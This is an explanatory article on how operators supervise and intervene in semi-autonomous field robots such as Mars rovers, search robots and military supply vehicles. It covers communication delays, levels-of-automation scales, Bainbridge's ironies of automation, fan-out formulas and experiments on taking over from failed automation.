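# Human oversight and intervention in semi-autonomous field robots

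## What field robots do alone and what their operators do

A semi-autonomous field robot is a mobile robot that works outside a controlled site, doing some tasks by itself and relying on people for others. Examples include planetary rovers, the tracked machines that rescue crews send into collapsed buildings, and many unmanned military vehicles. The operator is the person who plans for the robot, supervises it or steers it, usually from a distance. *Vehicle Teleoperation Interfaces* (Fong and Thorpe, 2001) traces remotely operated vehicles back to the early 1900s and their wide use to the 1970s. Onboard computers have since taken over much of the driving and sensing, but these robots still have operators. The way operators give commands and the link that carries those commands strongly affect what operators can usefully do.

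### Three ordinary jobs

NASA's Perseverance rover, which has worked in Mars's Jezero Crater since February 2021, normally drives a route that people drew. Planners on Earth study images of the terrain and data on the rover's condition, then lay out waypoints, locations for the rover to reach in turn. The waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to NASA. The planners send the route through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas. The rover then drives it alone, and the planners find out afterwards how the drive went. Software called AutoNav steers the rover around obstacles between waypoints, but according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it works only from the rover's own viewpoint and cannot plan far ahead.

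AI now does some of the planning as well. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had Anthropic's AI model Claude set the waypoints for drives of 210 and 246 metres. The engineers ran the waypoints through a simulation and made small changes. One change was at a narrow corridor where sand ripples were clearer in ground-level photographs, which Claude had not been given.

In a collapsed building, distances are shorter and nobody has a reliable map. A crew sets a tracked robot down at an opening, and an operator outside uses it to look for survivors, gas, fire and a route rescuers could follow. The robot can build a map from its laser scanner and pick out objects in its camera images, but a person has to check what it picks out. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) staged searches at a test site in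 Brisbane, with ropes, helmets and a mannequin for the robots to find. Their detection software could miss few objects only by producing many false alarms, so an operator reviewed each detection before it counted.

A military supply vehicle carries water, batteries or ammunition from a depot to troops some kilometres away, then returns. It may follow a track it has driven before by itself, but a washed-out ditch or a person in the way may well require the operator to step in. Fong and Thorpe describe military ground vehicles of the 1990s that accepted either speed and steering commands or waypoints. In *Telesystems*, a set of lectures for her robotics textbook, Murphy (2019) still described continuous remote steering as the usual practice for most American defence and public-safety robots.

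### One drive under four kinds of command

Suppose the operator of the tracked robot wants to see a stairwell at the far end of a corridor half covered in rubble.

Under teleoperation, the operator steers continuously, using a hand controller and the robot's camera feed. Fong and Thorpe use the word more broadly, for all driving at a distance, but the narrower sense identifies a distinct way of working. It requires a great deal of judgement from the operator and none from the robot. Murphy compares the view to looking through a keyhole. Fong and Thorpe cite a 1990 study from Sandia National Laboratories in which remote drivers commonly lost track of their surroundings, misjudged the vehicle's tilt and failed to notice obstacles.

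With waypoint control, the operator marks a point in the corridor, on a map or directly on the camera image, and the robot steers itself there. In *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) built a handheld controller that offered both kinds of marking alongside direct steering, because they thought no single method suited both cross-country driving and precise manoeuvring. The operator might set one point short of the rubble and another beyond it. If the gap is too narrow, the robot stops, and the operator has to find a better point or steer by hand.

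In supervisory control, the operator gives the robot a goal instead of a location, such as inspecting a stairwell and coming back, then watches its progress and steps in when something goes wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by comparing the operator to a supervisor who gives staff general directives and receives summaries back. In their strict definition, the computer "closes a control loop", which means that it senses the result of its own action and corrects the next one without waiting for a person. A robot does this when it drifts towards a corridor wall and straightens up unaided. It also does this on its way to a waypoint, so waypoint control is a modest form of supervisory control.

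Directed autonomy leaves still more to the robot. It chooses its next move from what remains unexplored on its map, and the operator influences that choice. In the system that Robinson and colleagues tested, the operator could assign a task outright or mark a region of the map as a priority, and software then gave each task to the robot best placed and equipped for it. For example, an operator who wants the stairwell explored can draw a box around it and go back to checking photographs. In the assisted missions on the Brisbane site, two experienced operators used this mode 70% of the time and steered by hand for about two minutes of each half-hour run.

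That kind of mixing is normal. Murphy distinguishes traded control, in which the operator and robot take turns, from shared control, in which both act at once, as when a person steers while the robot brakes for a wall. A takeover, in which the operator takes direct control from the robot, is a form of traded control and is often abrupt.

### The supervisor's five tasks

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five tasks, which Sheridan and Hennessy set out as a cycle. For the supply vehicle, the operator first plans which track to use, when to leave and when to give up. The operator then instructs the computer (many accounts call this teaching) by turning the plan into waypoints, speeds and limits. Monitoring means watching the vehicle and making small adjustments, such as lowering its speed on wet ground. Intervening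 means interrupting the automatic control to switch tasks or to handle an emergency manually. After the run, the operator learns from it, for example by routing the next trip around a ford that was deeper than the map suggested.

A later version of the list, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), puts diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. This seems right, since an operator who sees that a vehicle has stopped still has to find out why. "Intervention" is also used more broadly than Sheridan used it, for any human act that changes what the robot is doing, from setting a new waypoint to triggering an emergency stop.

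The operator's tasks run at different speeds in Sheridan and Hennessy's diagram. Monitoring and adjusting form an inner loop with little or no delay. Intervening leads back to new instructions after an intermediate interval, while learning leads back to planning after a long interval, forming the outer loop. A slow communication link therefore breaks the inner loop first and may leave the outer loop intact.

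The common phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's place in relation to the robot's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) uses "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the user makes the high-level decisions and the robot carries them out. A human "on the loop" watches a robot that acts by itself, and can stop or redirect it if they intervene in time. If the operator does nothing, a robot with a human in the loop waits for a decision, while one with a human on the loop carries on. A vehicle can combine the two by following its track while an operator watches, but waiting for permission at a crossing.

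### What the link rules out

Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and the operator seeing it, and between the operator sending a command and the robot receiving it. Engineers cannot remove the part due to the signal's travel time. A signal crosses a distance *d* in a time *t* = *d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a signal takes 1.3 seconds one way and about 2.6 seconds for the round trip. For Mars, the website New Space Economy gives a one-way time of 3 minutes 2 seconds at the closest approach and 22 minutes 17 seconds at the greatest separation. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, also gives a maximum of about 22 minutes. The European Space Agency's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* gives a range of roughly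 4 to 24 minutes.

Equipment adds to the delay caused by the signal's travel time. Trimble (2017), in *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars*, puts the total delay for a lunar rover at six seconds to more than forty, and concludes that joystick driving from Earth is impractical even on the Moon. NASA's *VIPER Lunar Operations*, the operating plan for a rover that is to look for ice near the Moon's south pole, assumes a delay of 6 to 10 seconds.

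A hazard may come into view while a rover is travelling at 10 centimetres a second, the low end of VIPER's planned speed between stops. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the rover keeps moving while the image travels to Earth and the command to stop travels back.

| Link | Delay, both ways | Ground covered at 10 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, light travel alone | 2.6 s | 0.26 m |
| Moon, VIPER plan | 6–10 s | 0.6–1 m |
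| Moon, slow link in Trimble's range | 40 s | 4 m |
| Mars, closest | 6 min 4 s | 36 m |
| Mars, farthest | 44 min 34 s | 267 m |

VIPER's drivers are to set a waypoint about every 4.5 metres, so with a 10-second delay they can still cancel a leg partway through. With a 40-second delay, the order to stop arrives at about the time the rover reaches the waypoint. With Mars at its farthest, a rover moving at VIPER's speed would finish a 210-metre drive, the length of Perseverance's on 8 December 2025, before any command could interrupt it. The Mars operator still plans, instructs and learns, and can intervene between drives, but the rover has to stop for rocks on its own.

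Operators on Earth can still drive a rover when signals are delayed by a few seconds. Soviet operators drove Lunokhod 1, which Fong and Thorpe count as one of the first exploration rovers, 10,540 metres in eleven months. One way to cope with the delay is the "move-and-wait" strategy described in Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, in which the operator commands a small movement and waits to see the result before commanding the next. This is slow, and supervisory control offered a way to avoid these waits. Sheridan adds that supervisory control helps even when there is no delay, wherever the machine has to react faster than a distant person can.

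Delays of this size also occur on Earth. Murphy puts the satellite relay delay at seven seconds for DarkStar, an American unmanned aircraft that crashed, and judges that its experts could not possibly have regained control in time. A supply vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour would cover 70 metres in seven seconds.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, also limits how an operator can control a robot. Steering by camera needs a constant stream of video, whereas sending a waypoint takes only a few numbers. Fong and Thorpe recommend direct control where bandwidth is high and delay is low, and supervisory control where bandwidth is low or delay is high. Perseverance sends 99.9% of its science data through passing orbiters, according to NASA JPL, so how soon its operators can see a drive depends on the orbiters' schedule as well as the speed of light.

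A short-range radio link has almost no light delay, but concrete and hills can block it, and an enemy can jam it by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Long interruptions in space are more predictable. McBrayer and colleagues expect the Sun to disrupt contact with Mars for two to three weeks about every 26 months, and controllers prepare by suspending operations. VIPER's planners allow for two weeks of silence each month and choose parking places where enough sunlight will reach the rover. Interruptions underground are harder to predict because they depend on how thick the walls are. The robots that Robinson and colleagues describe can drop radio relays as they go, and drive back towards the base until they have exchanged their data.

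Jamming is worse than either because the opponent chooses when it happens, and may well choose the moment when the operator most needs to step in. The operator cannot intervene once the link is lost. The vehicle then follows its lost-link behaviour, and the only human judgement still guiding it is that of the people who programmed this response in advance.

### Three reasons to keep a person

The most familiar reason for having an operator is that a person improves the result. Researchers can test this in experiments and field trials by running the same task with and without an operator. On the Brisbane site, robots directed by an operator found 90 of 96 hidden objects, and robots exploring by themselves found 81. In both conditions, people confirmed the finds and safety observers followed the robots with emergency stops, so the nine extra objects measure the value of directing the robots,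 not of having people there at all. With two expert operators and twelve runs, the trial is also weak evidence for a general figure.

An operator may also be worth having for rare problems, even if the robot does as well alone on an average day. In one pair of the Brisbane runs, an obstacle narrowed a passage. The unassisted robots got stuck in front of it, but in the matching run the operator got them past. Trials contain few such events, and testers can stage only the failures they have thought of. Operating records and accident investigations are better evidence about rare problems, although they seldom show how often an operator prevented trouble.

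Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. Murphy wants teleoperation always to be available, if only to retrieve a stuck robot, but warns against relying on it as a fallback unless the designers have planned a smooth transfer of control. She worries about the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching automation lose the awareness and skill they need to take over suddenly. She argues that, in general, the more autonomous the process, the harder it is for operators to react quickly and correctly.

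The remaining reason to involve an operator is that someone must be responsible for the consequences. Fong and colleagues tested a surveillance robot that detected movement near a door. The operator's screen showed the image and a question about whether this was an intruder and whether the robot should follow him. At that point, they write, the human "became responsible for deciding". This reason would hold even if software one day became better than a tired operator at telling intruders from colleagues, because somebody would still have to answer for the mistakes.

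Laws, military rules and engineering standards address who should be answerable, and accident investigations can establish what each person knew and when. Success rates cannot settle that question, but experiments can help show whether the operator had enough time and information to make a decision. Fong and colleagues suggest that if the operator does not reply within some period, the robot might sensibly start following a suspected intruder until the operator calls it off. That timeout would move the operator from in the loop to on the loop, and could leave them answerable for a pursuit that began before they had looked at the screen.

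## Theories of how to divide work between operator and robot

A timeout like the surveillance robot's changes who decides, even though the robot's sensors stay the same. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to place such differences on a scale. Psychologists have asked how partial automation affects the people who still have to work with it, and roboticists have tried to calculate how many robots one person can look after. Most of this work is theoretical. Designers can use it to find a weakness in a design or set an upper limit on the number of robots per person, but not to determine how often the weakness causes trouble on a real site.

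### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out the best-known scale of automation levels in a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Nobody could then build a fully autonomous undersea robot, so the practical question was how much a computer should help the person in charge. Most later writers use the wording of the scale from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. For a supply vehicle that reaches a washed-out track, the levels would mean roughly the following.

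| Level | What the computer does | At the washed-out track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds a detour and steers along it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen shows every passable detour |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one detour |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The vehicle waits for a yes, then drives |
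| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The vehicle sets off after 30 seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The vehicle takes the detour and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The operator has to ask why the vehicle is late |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Software judges whether the detour is worth reporting |
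| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The vehicle takes the detour and accepts no instructions |

Different things change along the scale, so its levels are not equal steps. From level 2 to level 4, the computer narrows the options and the person still chooses. At level 5 the robot acts only if the operator approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects, which is the difference between being in the loop and being on the loop. From level 7 to level 9, the vehicle drives the same way and only its reporting changes, although that can matter a good deal to an operator who does not know there is anything to ask about.

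The scale doesn't measure how well the machine does its job. A robot that ignores its operator is at level 10 even if it works badly, and so ranks above a better robot that asks first. The scale also leaves out who starts the automation. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes systems in which the operator delegates a task, for example by setting waypoints, from systems in which the automation steps in ahead of the operator for safety or efficiency. A robot can use both kinds of automation during a single drive.

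### Grading four functions separately

A single number also lumps together seeing, judging and acting. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four functions and grade each one from fully manual to fully automatic. The first is acquiring information, which covers pointing the sensors and recording what they pick up. The second is analysing that information, for example to produce a map or a warning that the battery will run low. The third is choosing an action, and the fourth is carrying it out. The designer then decides which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues think this decision needs care because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

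Perseverance and the search robots from the Brisbane trial are useful to grade together. The rover is on a drive that people planned, with its AutoNav software on, and the search robots are exploring under directed autonomy.

| Function | Rover drive | Search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the rover images the ground ahead as it goes | High: the scanner and cameras run without instructions |
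| Analysing it | Mixed: software finds nearby obstacles, people judge the terrain along the route | Mixed: software builds the map, a person checks each object it picks out |
| Choosing an action | Low for the route, high for steering around a rock | Fairly high: the robot picks where to explore unless the operator assigns a task |
| Carrying it out | High: the rover drives alone | High, apart from short spells of steering by hand |

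The two robots' operators do quite different work, even though both robots would probably rank near the top of a single scale of autonomy because they drive themselves. The rover's planners mostly make decisions, before the drive begins, while the search operator mostly analyses information as the robots move. If the link fails, the rover can still finish its planned drive. The search robot can keep exploring, but nobody can confirm that the shape in its photograph is a helmet. Better object recognition would save the search operator a lot of effort but do little for the planners on Earth.

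The grades describe the vehicle, ground software and people together, so they can also change even when the robot does not. When Claude drafted Perseverance's waypoints, the choice of route moved from near the bottom of the scale to about level 4 or 5, since people still had to approve it. The rover's driving was no more automatic than before.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, apply the model to unmanned military vehicles. They recommend high automation for acquiring and analysing information, but only moderate automation for choosing actions unless the software is perfectly reliable, which it rarely is. Wrong information does limited damage because the operator still has to weigh the options, but an operator given a wrong recommendation may follow it without looking for alternatives. This risk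 grows as the software improves, because people have little reason to check for errors when they are rare. Simulator experiments with imperfect decision aids suggest the same.

This seems broadly right, though the line between analysing and choosing is less clear than in the model. Software that hides its least confident detections from the search operator is in effect choosing where the operator looks. The operator can reject a false alarm, but a survivor the software missed never appears on the screen. High automation of analysis is therefore safe only where misses are rare or the operator can still check the raw images.

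Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also grade THAAD, an American system in service for intercepting ballistic missiles. They rate its automation relatively high for acquiring information, analysing it and choosing an action, but low for carrying the action out, so a person keeps control over execution. The separate grades show that a person makes a late check on a decision that software has largely prepared, which an average grade of "moderately automated" would hide. The relatively high grade for choosing an action is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep lethal decisions at a moderate level of automation.

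### Bainbridge's ironies

The four grades describe the machine's share of the work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was more interested in the work left to the human operator. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Her central claim is that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

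In one approach, the designer thinks operators are unreliable and tries to get rid of them. The designer automates whatever is well enough understood and leaves the operator the tasks the designer cannot automate, whether or not people are good at them. Often nobody has thought about how to support the operator in these tasks, which are usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

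Operators need manual skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. After months of only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. An operator who has lost skill also has trouble telling whether a bad response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own correction. This loss matters more because the automation normally hands over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual to handle.

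The operator of a supply vehicle could easily end up in this position. Suppose the vehicle follows its track by itself for weeks and requests help only on flooded or broken ground. The operator gets no practice on the easy stretches, where a mistake would do little harm, and learns how the vehicle brakes and handles only once it is sliding.

Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace using the knowledge and seeing whether it worked. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need short-term knowledge of what the process is doing and what it is about to do. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. Someone who has to take over in seconds must act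 without it. Together, these losses make up the out-of-the-loop problem.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

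How much of this applies to a field robot depends mainly on whether the robot can stop safely. Bainbridge makes a similar distinction. She recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and sees more difficulty in processes that somebody has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A rover on firm ground can stop and wait a day while people study the problem, so a planner on Earth rarely faces the sudden takeover that worried her. A tracked robot on a rubble slope is in between, since it can stop but may slide. Stopping also does not restore lost skill. A novice who steered by hand as rarely as the Brisbane operators did would get little practice at the driving that is hardest for the robot.

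Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is not feasible. The practice should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She wants automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can mask it until it is beyond control. A robot that keeps correcting for a slipping track should therefore report that it is correcting. She adds that if a person has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a pace and by a method that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

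Variable autonomy can also give operators practice, by changing the level of automation during a mission. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe changes triggered by critical events, a model of the operator, or measurements of the operator's performance and bodily state, and see them as a way to limit over-reliance and loss of skill. Critics have objected that such changes make the system less predictable, and Bainbridge had already noted that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling even when they choose the moment themselves. A robot that hands back control because its operator seems bored could do so when the operator has too little time to adjust.

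Bainbridge's paper makes an argument about causes and cites some studies in support, but it doesn't estimate how much skill an operator loses in a month. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" to mean any solution that makes the problem bigger, and they apply the idea to training, procedures and design as well as automation. Bainbridge had already found one such case in training, where plants taught people to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a situation. She also thought that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, might require the most spending on training, but organizations usually treat reliable machines as a reason to train fewer people.

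### The dispute over levels

American military planners used the levels as roadmaps, which Sheridan had not intended. A vehicle programme progressed by climbing from one level to the next. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, advised the US Department of Defense to stop using them this way. The Board's task force had reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the department had paid for, and judged them unhelpful for design and in some ways harmful.

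It argues in part that no vehicle has a single level of automation. A mission involves many functions, some running at once, and the way people and software share each one can change from minute to minute. In the rover drive, for example, a person chooses the route and software chooses the way around a rock. Calling the whole vehicle "level 7" leaves out how each function is shared, which a designer needs to know.

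The task force's other main complaint was that when progress means reaching a higher level of autonomy, engineers build functions for the machine and neglect the screens and tools that would help an operator understand it. It called the resulting designs brittle because they work in expected conditions but break down in others, and the services then have to add staff to fill the gaps. It also thought that talk of levels made commanders fear machines beyond anyone's control, although in its view humans supervise all such systems at some level.

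The Defense Science Board wanted designers to ask three sets of questions instead. The first covers who needs help from the software, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander. The second covers how the division of work should change between the start, middle and end of a mission. The third covers what each gain makes worse elsewhere. For example, a supply vehicle that follows its planned route very efficiently may be slow to recognise that the plan no longer makes sense. These are good questions for designers to discuss, but the answers don't give a system a grade.

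The evidence that levels caused the damage is weaker. The task force drew on briefings and its members' knowledge of military programmes, and did not compare projects that used levels with similar ones that did not. It reports that as many as 170 people might support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. But it also explains that planners had expected to run 20 such patrols and then had to run 85 around the clock, which would have strained the staff under any theory of autonomy. The task force's advice also rests partly on the claim that Sheridan's levels were misused, since it describes them as a vocabulary for how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment.

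Numbered levels can still be defended, because engineers who write a specification have to state what the machine may do without asking. "The vehicle shall wait for approval before entering a crossing" is a level 5 requirement, "the vehicle shall report every change of route after making it" is level 7, and a tester can check both. The advice of Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo to automate decisions only moderately would have no clear meaning without some scale to define "moderately". Researchers also need grades to compare an aid that lists every option with one that names only the best, and they would probably invent new numbers if the existing ones were removed.

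In a journal issue devoted to levels of automation (LOAs), David Kaber of North Carolina State University collected criticisms of them, including that "some LOAs should not be used", according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning, who replied to Kaber in that debate, agree with much of the criticism. They accept that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can be frustratingly far from what happens in real life. This counts against the four-function model as well as the ten levels, since its functions follow stages of human information processing.

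The dispute is easier to settle when description is separated from prediction. Grades for a specific function in a specific phase of a mission are useful in a contract or an experiment, but they are poor evidence that the people and the robot will work well together. A single grade for a whole vehicle is not much use for description or prediction. Some engineers don't use grades and instead start with what the person and the robot need from each other, an approach called coactive design.

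### How many robots one person can run

Levels of either kind don't specify how much of an operator's time a robot will need. In the early 2000s, Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University approached this question through the idea of neglect. They observed that ignoring a robot resembles having a slow link to it, because an operator who turns from robot A to robot B voluntarily delays control of robot A. Methods that engineers devised for distant robots should therefore also help with neglected ones.

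They plotted a robot's effectiveness against the time since the operator last attended to it. A teleoperated robot starts high but falls almost at once when the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot has a lower but flat line, since the operator's attention makes no difference to it. A robot with waypoints does well until it runs out of them. The flat line was particularly low in 2001 because the group's autonomous mode could only wander and draw a map. The Brisbane robots would have a higher one. The group's mode closest to directed autonomy followed the principle that "an ounce of direction is worth a ton of intervention" and let the operator mark goals and dangers on a map.

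Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived a number from the curve. Someone first sets a threshold for the lowest acceptable effectiveness, such as a minimum speed towards the goal. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot stays above that threshold without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back above the threshold. Working out what is wrong often takes up most of IT.

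Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the operator for IT of that. The share of the operator's time that one robot takes is IT/(NT + IT). An operator has only one whole share to give, so the largest number of robots, the fan-out or FO, is one divided by that fraction:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, the fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. The operator spends 30 seconds on the first robot, then 30 seconds on each of the other four. Those four take 120 seconds in total, which is how long the first robot can manage alone, so the operator returns to it just as it needs help. For pure teleoperation, the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is one.

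Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but changing one can affect the other. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may run for 240 seconds instead of 120, but if those instructions take 60 seconds to write, the fan-out is still five. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Slowing the robot on a timed search would raise fan-out without improving the search, but it may be sensible if the robot is supposed to examine everything on the way.

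Operators need not spend their spare time on more robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat a robot's tolerance of neglect as a guide to how much else its operator can do, whether running another machine or doing a different task. A search operator with 120 free seconds might well do better to check photographs than to run another robot.

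Five is an ideal figure, because no robot in the calculation ever has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula for unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). A robot may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another. It may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help, which can take seconds or minutes. It also waits while the operator thinks, but they count that as part of IT. The other two make up the wait time, WT:

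FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each interaction in the example follows a 30-second wait, the fan-out is 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3 robots, down from five.

The formula counts the whole wait as time that takes up the operator's attention. That is reasonable if the operator spends those 30 seconds finding the right screen and remembering what the robot was doing. It is less accurate when the robot is waiting in a queue, because the operator is busy with another robot whose interaction time the formula has already counted. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

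In one simulation, where one person supervised four highly automated UAVs, waiting lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because the operator lost situation awareness. Capacity still fell by 36% under management by exception (level 6), in which the automation proceeds unless the operator objects. This should have removed most of the queue, but it could not make the operator notice what was happening.

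They also cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the five-robot example, each robot takes 20% of the operator's attention, so the operator is always busy. A 70% limit allows only three robots, even if none of them ever has to wait for the operator.

### What goes wrong with the estimate in the field

The arithmetic works when the robots are alike, operate independently and ask for help at regular intervals, and when the operator can switch between them without losing time or concentration. All of these conditions fail at a disaster site, usually at the same time.

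Irregular intervals can make robots wait for the operator even when no one is careless. If the averages stay at 120 and 30 seconds but individual times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones, the standard queueing calculation for one repairer and several machines gives an average wait of about 37 seconds for five robots. An average of 3.2 robots would then be working at any moment, compared with four on the perfect schedule. Three robots under the same random conditions would keep an average of 2.2 working, so adding two more robots puts only one more to work.

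Problems in the field also tend to affect several robots at once. Smoke that blinds one camera may blind them all, and heavy rain can soften a whole road. If all five robots stop together, the last one waits two minutes before the operator begins on it. An average taken over a quiet afternoon is a poor guide to such a moment, which may be the one the team wanted an operator for.

Robots are not independent, because they share space. Olsen and Goodrich mention robots that start in the same corner and block each other, and tasks with two targets, where a third robot has nothing useful to do. In a tunnel, a stalled robot can block the only route. If it was also carrying a radio relay, the robots beyond it may lose their link, and the operator then has to deal with several robots instead of one. Robots can also reduce the operator's work by sorting out their own traffic or dividing the search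 among themselves. In either case, a neglect time measured with one robot on its own is the wrong number to put in the formula.

Switching between robots takes effort because the operator has to remember where each one was, what it was doing and which mode it was in. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort of each interaction to rise with the number of robots because working memory is limited. If running five robots stretches each interaction from 30 to 40 seconds, the fan-out falls to four, and the operator can no longer keep up with all five. Bainbridge's plant operators needed at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for one process, so 10 extra seconds may be optimistic for a complicated site.

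Distrust also shortens a robot's neglect time in practice, because an operator who doubts the robot checks on it before it needs help, however capable its software is. Checking early may be justified. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end. It scores well on current effectiveness, although a person watching the map can see that it will have to come back out.

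For these reasons, measuring fan-out is better than calculating it from the behaviour of a single robot. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team stops improving, or giving an operator more robots than anyone could use and counting how many are working effectively at a time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then use the measured fan-out to calculate interaction effort, which is hard to observe because much of it is thinking. If robots with a neglect time of 120 seconds yield a measured fan-out of four, each interaction takes 120/(4 − 1) = 40 seconds, however briefly the operator touches the controls.

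The estimate also assumes that the operator handles robots one at a time. An operator who commands groups is not bound by that limit, as in later trials with a swarm of 100 robots, but knows less about each robot. Disaster teams have tended instead to count how many people each robot needs, and Murphy and Burke's staffing formula starts from that number.

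## Experiments on monitoring and taking over

Bainbridge explained why people who only watch automation should be bad at taking over from it, but she did not measure how bad. Experimenters can measure this by letting software run a task for a while, making it fail on purpose and recording what the person does next. Because they choose the failure, they can give the same one to groups that have had different amounts of help from the software, which nobody can do with a real accident. However, most participants in these experiments have been students, and few of the experiments have used robots.

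### When the software stops helping

Endsley and Kiris ran a much-cited test of the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. Some participants shared the decisions with the program to varying degrees, and others only watched it decide. Then the program failed, and all the participants had to navigate without it.

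Participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept, and participants who had still made some of the decisions coped better than those who had only watched.

Boredom, misplaced trust or the different feedback people get when they are not acting themselves could explain this, but Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. An operator who picks a detour for a supply vehicle has to compare the tracks and will remember why one was no good, while an operator who watches software pick it can study the same map attentively and retain much less. If that is right, operators need to make some decisions themselves as well as stay alert.

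### Eighteen experiments together

Several researchers have since looked for the same pattern across many tasks. They expect more automation to help while it works but hurt more when it fails, and they call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises and defends a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that some of them published in 2014. The degree of automation (DOA) increases when software does more of one function, such as analysing information, or takes on a later function, such as choosing the action.

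Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which ranges from +1 (the two rankings agree completely) to −1 (one is the reverse of the other).

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
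|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The best-supported result is that automation helps in routine work. Five of the nine experiments on failure found worse recovery with more automation. The result for situation awareness was barely statistically significant, and the result for workload narrowly missed significance. These results do not measure how much performance people lost, because a two-second delay and a ruined process would receive the same rank.

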